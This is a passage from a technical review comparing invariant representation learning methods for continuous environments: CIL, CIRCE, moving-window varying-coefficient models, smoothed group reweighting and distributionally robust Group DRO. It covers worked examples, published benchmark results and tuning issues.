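$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[t\mid\Phi(X),Y]-\mathbb{E}[t\mid\Phi(X)]\big)^2\Big],$$

the average squared change in the expected date when the label becomes known. In the example, it is 0.0017 for colour and 0 for shape.

Sampling noise adds little to either figure. With two shapes and two labels, $g$ estimates only four average dates, each from thousands of the 50,000 images. Chance differences between these averages would give shape an expected penalty of about 0.000003, roughly 1/500 of colour's. This ratio is the same whether the images have a hundred distinct dates or 50,000. REx, by contrast, penalised shape more than colour once each image had its own bin.

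The advantage is smaller when the features are continuous, because hardly any two images have the same features and $g$ has to estimate the average date from images with similar ones. It could memorise the dates if it is very flexible, or miss a real difference if it is very simple. CIL replaces grouping dates with ordinary regression, which is often easier but still needs enough data.

CIL doesn't remove the risk noted earlier for the house-price data. A model that keeps the year built among its features has a penalty of zero, because both networks predict that year perfectly.

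### Drifts that leave the average date unchanged

Lin and colleagues prove that the penalty is zero exactly when the average date, given the features, is the same for every label. The proof assumes that $h$ and $g$ are flexible enough to represent these averages. But the invariance condition requires the whole distribution of dates, not only the average, to match across labels.

Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the middle half of the year and 70% in the first and last quarters. Colour is clearly unstable, but its relation to the label is symmetric around the middle of the year:

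| Images | Average date | Standard deviation of date |
|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with label | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Colour disagrees with label | 0.5 | 0.34 |

The label changes the spread of the dates but not their average, so colour has a CIL penalty of zero at any $\lambda$. Colour is right 80% of the time overall and shape 75%, so CIL would keep both. With three equal bins, colour's agreement with the label would visibly vary by date, at 75%, 90% and 75%, but with two equal bins it would average 80% in both.

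IRM also compares averages, but of the label, and when the label has only two values, its average determines its whole distribution. Dates have many values, so very different distributions of dates can have the same average. The paper's claim that the two approaches are equivalent for discrete environments is based on an example with only two environments, where the average environment number also determines the whole distribution.

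Fast cycles cause a similar problem. If colour's agreement with the label follows a sine wave that completes $k$ cycles over the period, the penalty on colour is proportional to $1/k^2$. With a daily cycle and a year of data, the penalty is about 130,000 times smaller than with a single cycle over the year, and far below the sampling noise. If each cycle starts at a peak, the penalty is zero even when $k$ is 1. Using the time of day as the index instead of the date would stop fast cycles from shrinking the penalty, but the penalty would still be zero for cycles that start at a peak.

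Both problems can be fixed by having $h$ and $g$ predict several functions of the date at once, since the theorem also holds when the index is a vector. In the symmetric example, adding the squared distance from the middle of the year would be enough, because its average is 0.076 when colour agrees with the label and 0.115 when it doesn't. For a cycle, the sine and cosine of the time of day would work. Someone still has to guess what kind of drift to look for, as they do when choosing bins.

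### CIL against the best binned results

Lin and colleagues compare CIL with binned methods on simulated and real data. For each task and network, the table uses the highest binned score in any of their results, which is sometimes higher than the score in their summary tables. The last column is the gap divided by its standard error, estimated from three to five runs of each method.

| Dataset | Best binned result | CIL | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
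|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit data, linear drift | 55.8 ± 12.5 (REx, 4 bins) | 61.0 ± 6.6 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Logit data, sine drift | 69.9 ± 2.4 (IRMv1, 4 bins) | 76.3 ± 5.0 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Coloured MNIST, linear drift | 50.0 ± 0.3 (IRMv1, 2 bins) | 57.2 ± 6.9 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| Coloured MNIST, sine drift | 55.0 ± 1.7 (REx, 4 bins) | 59.5 ± 8.7 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| House prices | 75.4 ± 1.0 (IRMv1, 50 bins) | 79.3 ± 0.8 | 3.9 | more than 5 |
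| Insurance fraud | 74.4 ± 1.3 (REx, 2 bins) | 75.0 ± 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Alipay server load | 66.5 ± 0.1 (IRMv1, hourly bins) | 71.3 ± 0.04 | 4.8 | about 100 |

CIL has the highest score in every row, but only its leads on house prices and Alipay are clearly larger than the variation between runs. The leads on the logit data with sine drift and on Coloured MNIST with linear drift are suggestive. The other three leads could easily be due to chance.

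The 0.04 given for CIL's Alipay result understates its uncertainty. In a separate experiment with different settings for $h$ and $g$, the best network size gave 70.4% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. CIL's lead over hourly bins is still real, because 70.4% is almost four points higher, a gap of more than five standard errors.

On Coloured MNIST with linear drift, CIL's training accuracy was also only 57.4%, whereas a model using shape alone would score 75% on both the training and test sets. CIL therefore stopped relying on colour but learned little about shape, perhaps because some runs stayed near chance.

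CIL did much better on the version with 1,024 bins and a single change in the middle, scoring 67.2% compared with 58.3% for the best of nine other methods. Its score was about the same as IRM's with the two original environments. A single jump between the two halves of the index changes the average date, which favours CIL.

On the yearbook portraits from Wild-Time, CIL scored 71.2% in the worst test period. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 69.6%, ERM 63.1% and Group DRO with sliding windows 61.0%. The comparison has no standard deviations, and the other methods' scores come from Wild-Time. For those methods, the column labelled as accuracy on the training period contains Wild-Time's average scores on later years. If CIL's 82.9% in that column is also an average over later years, it is slightly below the average for stochastic weight averaging.

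The 2024 version of the paper adds a comparison with ZIN, which learns its groups from the index. ZIN scored 77.5% on house prices, 73.3% on insurance fraud and 59.0% on Alipay. It beat the best binned result on house prices, so some of CIL's lead there may come from avoiding badly placed cuts rather than from avoiding groups altogether. On Alipay, ZIN scored 12 points below CIL and more than seven points below hourly bins.

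### A penalty that compares whole distributions

Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, introduce a penalty that can detect any kind of dependence on a continuous attribute. They call it CIRCE, for Conditional Independence Regression Covariance. It requires the learned features $\varphi(X)$ to be independent of the attribute $Z$ once the label is known:

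$$\varphi(X)\perp Z\mid Y.$$

The label can also be continuous, which makes the condition hard to check during training because a small batch contains few examples with similar labels. CIRCE does most of the computation before training.

It first represents each attribute value $z$ by a long list of features $\psi(z)$, defined by a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two values are. With a Gaussian kernel, matching the averages of these features matches the whole distribution of $z$, including its spread. A kernel ridge regression then estimates the average of $\psi(Z)$ at each label value $y$, written $\mu(y)$, from $M$ examples set aside for this purpose. Subtracting it leaves a residual

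$$r_i=\psi(z_i)-\mu(y_i),$$

the part of example $i$'s attribute that the label doesn't explain. In each training batch of $B$ examples, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i,j}k(\varphi_i,\varphi_j)\,k(y_i,y_j)\,\langle r_i,r_j\rangle,$$

where $k$ is a kernel and the last factor is the inner product of two residuals. The sum is large when examples with similar features and labels also have similar residuals, which means that the features still carry information about the attribute. With suitable kernels and unlimited data, the penalty is zero only if the condition holds exactly.

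The regression doesn't involve the features, so it only has to run once. Under favourable assumptions, the error in the penalty shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{B}+1/M^{1/4}$, so halving the second term takes sixteen times as many examples in the regression. The regression is much easier with a two-valued label, because $\mu(y)$ is then the average of $\psi(Z)$ in each class.

CIRCE would detect the symmetric drift that CIL misses. If $Z$ is the date, colour depends on $Z$ given the label, and a Gaussian kernel can detect the difference in spread. Shape doesn't depend on the date, so CIRCE would not penalise it.

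### CIRCE's experiments

One image experiment uses dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes at different positions. The model predicts an object's vertical position, and the object's horizontal position is the spurious attribute. In training, the two positions are correlated, and Pogodin and colleagues add noise to the vertical position shown in the image. Horizontal position is therefore a useful shortcut during training, but it fails at test time.

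Like CIRCE, two other penalties avoid bins. HSCIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt Conditional Independence Criterion, also uses kernels but has to repeat part of the regression in every batch. GCM, the Generalised Covariance Measure, uses residuals of the attribute itself rather than residuals of features computed from it, so it can miss non-linear dependence. When the two positions were linearly related, CIRCE matched GCM under strong regularisation and beat HSCIC. When the relationship was non-linear, CIRCE did best, HSCIC came second and GCM did poorly.

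The other experiment uses the Extended Yale-B face photographs of 28 people. The model estimates the camera angle, and the direction of the light is the spurious attribute. CIRCE slightly outperformed HSCIC at the best penalty weight, while GCM was numerically unstable. Pogodin and colleagues present both image experiments as curves without a table of scores, so CIRCE's margin is hard to state precisely.

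They do give numbers for two small simulations. The invariance score measures how much predictions change when the attribute changes, and zero is best.

| Simulation | Error without penalty | Error with CIRCE | Invariance score without penalty | Invariance score with CIRCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.0002 | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.00000009 |
| Case 2 | 0.027 | 1.168 | 0.258 | less than 0.000000001 |

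The data are scaled to a variance of 1, so the error in case 2 is about what a constant prediction would achieve. A constant prediction also has a perfect invariance score. HSCIC and GCM had almost the same errors as CIRCE in both cases, so these simulations don't distinguish the methods.

The experiments show that CIRCE can work with continuous attributes. None of them includes a binned penalty, so they don't show that CIRCE works better than cutting the attribute into five or ten groups and comparing the features within each range of labels.

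### CIRCE's condition is not the invariance condition

CIRCE's condition restricts the features given the label, while the invariance condition restricts the label given the features. The better choice for a dataset depends on the causal relationships among its variables.

In the tinted digits, the label influences the colour. Shape and intensity are independent once the label is known, so shape satisfies CIRCE's condition and colour violates it. This is the correct result, and the opposite of what the invariance condition gave when bins of intensity served as environments. Pogodin and colleagues cite an argument that their condition is well motivated when the label causes the input.

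The positions reverse when a feature causes the label. Suppose a disease affects 50% of people exposed to a chemical and 10% of everyone else, and these risks never change. Exposure is then an invariant feature. If the share of the population exposed rises from 20% to 50% over a decade, the share of patients who were exposed rises from 56% to 83%. Exposure therefore depends on the date even among people with the same diagnosis, so CIRCE with the date as $Z$ would penalise it, while IRM and CIL would not.

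CIRCE is therefore a natural replacement for binning an attribute that the label influences, such as colour in Coloured MNIST, while CIL can replace binning an index variable.

### Jet mass in particle physics

Particle physicists have a similar problem when they search for new particles in jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. A new particle would appear as a bump in the distribution of jet masses. Physicists use a classifier called a tagger to remove ordinary background jets before looking for the bump. If the tagger lets through more background at some masses than at others, it can create a false bump.

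The tagger's score should therefore be independent of mass among background jets. This is CIRCE's condition applied to one value of the label. A binned penalty compares the scores in different mass ranges. Unbinned alternatives include a second network trained to predict the mass from the score, and distance correlation, which compares the difference in score between each pair of jets with their difference in mass.

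Binning is risky here because the false bump may be narrower than a bin. Suppose a tagger passes 15% of background jets in a range 10 units wide and 10% everywhere else. In a 50-unit bin that contains this range, with jets spread evenly, the pass rate is 11%, so the excess shrinks from 5 percentage points to 1. But an unbinned penalty can also miss a narrow bump, because the bump affects few pairs of jets and barely improves predictions of the mass.

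### A moving window instead of fixed bins

Varying-coefficient models estimate how a relationship changes along the index. Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, use one for continuous environments:

$$Y=\alpha(U)^\top W+\beta^\top Z+N.$$

Here $U$ is the index, $W$ contains the inputs whose effects drift, $Z$ contains those whose effects stay fixed, and $N$ is noise. To estimate $\alpha$ at a given date, the method gives most weight to examples from nearby dates and none to those outside a window. Every date has its own window, so there are no cut points.

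The window's half-width $h$, called the bandwidth, takes over the role of bin width. For $n$ examples, the error in the estimated drift is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/h)}{nh}}+h^2.$$

A wider window contains more examples and gives a less noisy estimate, but it also averages over more of the drift. Du and Xiang fix $h$ at 0.1 in a simulation with 800 training examples spread over an index from 0 to 1, so a typical window contains about 160 examples. Bins of the same width would contain as many, but there would be only five of them.

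A moving window also blurs the drift less than binning does. The fastest drift in the simulation completes two cycles over the index. A bin 0.2 wide, centred on a peak, would keep 76% of its swing, while the weighted window keeps about 85% because it gives less weight to its edges. Windows can also be centred on every peak, unlike bins with fixed cut points.

Du and Xiang use these estimates for a harder problem than the one IRM addresses. They allow the effect of a cause on the outcome to change arbitrarily, so that even the true causes violate the invariance condition. Their method works by finding another variable that reveals the change. In their example,

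$$Y=aX_1+X_2+N_Y,\qquad X_3=Y+X_1+N_3,$$

where $a$ differs between environments and all the noise terms and other inputs are independent with variance 1. The best prediction of $Y$ from all three inputs depends on $a$. But it can also be written as

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[X_3\mid X_1,X_2]-X_1+\tfrac12X_3,$$

whose coefficients are the same in every environment. The first term contains $a$, but a learner can estimate it in a new environment without any labels, because it involves only inputs.

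Unlike IRM and CIL, which use only training data, this method needs unlabelled test inputs. It also assumes linear relationships, and its basic version searches through combinations of inputs, about 143 million of them for 15 inputs. Du and Xiang therefore limit their continuous simulation to five variables. In that simulation, they compare their method only with ordinary least squares, not with a version that bins the index. Their test on COVID case numbers uses five cities as environments, so it doesn't test the moving window.

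Their theory shows that if a method fits a separate regression in each environment, its error depends on the size of the smallest one, so a bin with few examples can be a problem. For dates with few examples, a moving window can also use examples from neighbouring dates, provided the relationship changes smoothly. A window that crosses a sudden jump would mix examples from before and after it.

### Sharing information between bins

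Some methods keep the bins but treat them as related. Xu and colleagues define each group by a target bin and an attribute value. They smooth the group sizes, then give more training weight to examples from rare groups.

The smoothing works in two directions. Within each attribute value, nearby targets contribute to one another's estimated frequency. Across attribute values, the smoothed size of the group with target bin $b$ and attribute $a$ is

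$$\tilde n_{(b,a)}=\sum_{a'}K_{aa'}\,n_{(b,a')},$$

where $n_{(b,a')}$ is the original count and $K_{aa'}$ measures how similar two attribute values are. One version calculates this similarity from the distributions of the target and another from the network's learned features. Each example's weight is the product of two terms, which fall as its estimated target frequency and its group's smoothed size rise.

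For a continuous attribute such as skin tone, the similarity could depend on the distance between bins. Suppose a bin with five images lies in a row of bins with 200 each. Weighting by the inverse of the count would give each of the five images 40 times the weight of an image in a neighbouring bin. If each smoothed count is half the bin's own count plus a quarter of each neighbour's, the ratio falls to about 1.5. The five images would then have much less influence on training, which helps if they are noisy examples of a gradual trend but does harm if the relationship really changes in that bin.

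Xu and colleagues apply their method to attributes that are already categories, such as ethnicity, country and camera identity, and don't test it on a binned continuous attribute. The smoothing also changes only the training weights, so it would not remove the sampling noise from a REx penalty.

The extension of Group DRO by Jo, Kim and Chae also guards against changes inside a group, which the ordinary version does not:

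$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}_g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{U}_g$ is a set of distributions close to the one observed in group $g$.

This could help against rules that rely on differences in shade within a bin, such as the colour-only rule that was right 66% of the time in all four groups of tinted digits. If up to 20% of a group's images could move from shades the rule classifies correctly to shades it misclassifies, the rule's worst-case accuracy would fall to 46%. A rule based on shape would still be right 75% of the time.

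The result depends on which changes $\mathcal{U}_g$ allows. If images could change shape as easily as shade, the shape rule would lose accuracy too. The size of $\mathcal{U}_g$ also matters, because a very small set gives ordinary Group DRO and a very large one makes the learner guard against shifts that will never happen. The user therefore has to choose both the bins and the size of the set.

### Tuning and checking the alternatives

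Every method in this section has other settings to choose, either instead of the number of bins or in addition to it. CIL's settings include the sizes of the networks $h$ and $g$, the learning rates, the penalty weight and when in training the penalty begins. Lin and colleagues used penalty weights from 100 on the yearbook portraits to 100,000 on house prices. These weights are not directly comparable, because the penalty depends on the units of the index. Measuring dates from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 1 would make the penalty a million times larger.

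On Alipay, accuracy stayed at about 70% for penalty weights from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and fell to 67.6% at a weight of 100. Accuracy was more sensitive to the size of the two networks. With 32 hidden units instead of 64, it fell to 64.2%, below the 66.5% that IRMv1 achieved with hourly bins. With 128 to 512 units, it was between 68% and 69%.

Replacing squared error with absolute error makes the networks predict the median date instead of the mean. In the 2024 version, this change raised CIL's score on insurance fraud from 75.0% to 76.5% but lowered its score on Alipay from 71.3% to 68.5%. Choosing whichever error gave the higher test score on each dataset would favour CIL, just as picking the best number of bins favours the binned methods.

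CIL's adversarial penalty is small when the features are invariant, but it is also small when $g$ is too simple or hasn't trained for long enough to use the label. Lin and colleagues prove a finite-sample guarantee for the training procedure, but it assumes a form of convexity that neural networks generally lack. One way to check the features is to freeze them after training, fit new versions of $h$ and $g$, and compare their errors on held-out data.

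CIRCE avoids adversarial training, and cross-validation can set the ridge parameter and the label's kernel width without any data from the test distribution. The user still has to choose the penalty weight and the other kernel widths. In the dSprites experiments, Pogodin and colleagues used different kernel settings for the attribute in the linear and non-linear cases because the attribute's scale differed. Too wide a kernel makes most attribute values look alike, while too narrow a kernel makes each value look unrelated to the rest, much like bins with a single example.

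Examples used for the regression can also stay in the training set. On dSprites, Pogodin and colleagues used about 5,900 examples for the regression and 590,000 for training, and keeping the 5,900 in the training set as well made little difference. The regression requires calculations on a matrix with a row and a column for each of its examples, so large sets take a lot of computation. An approximation with random features reduces the computation needed for the penalty in each batch.

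Bins are easier to inspect. Anyone can count the examples in each bin, plot how often colour agrees with the label, and move the cut points to see whether the pattern changes. The same plot can help tune a continuous method. A steady trend suits CIL with the plain date as its index, while a mid-range peak is a reason to add the squared date or use a kernel.
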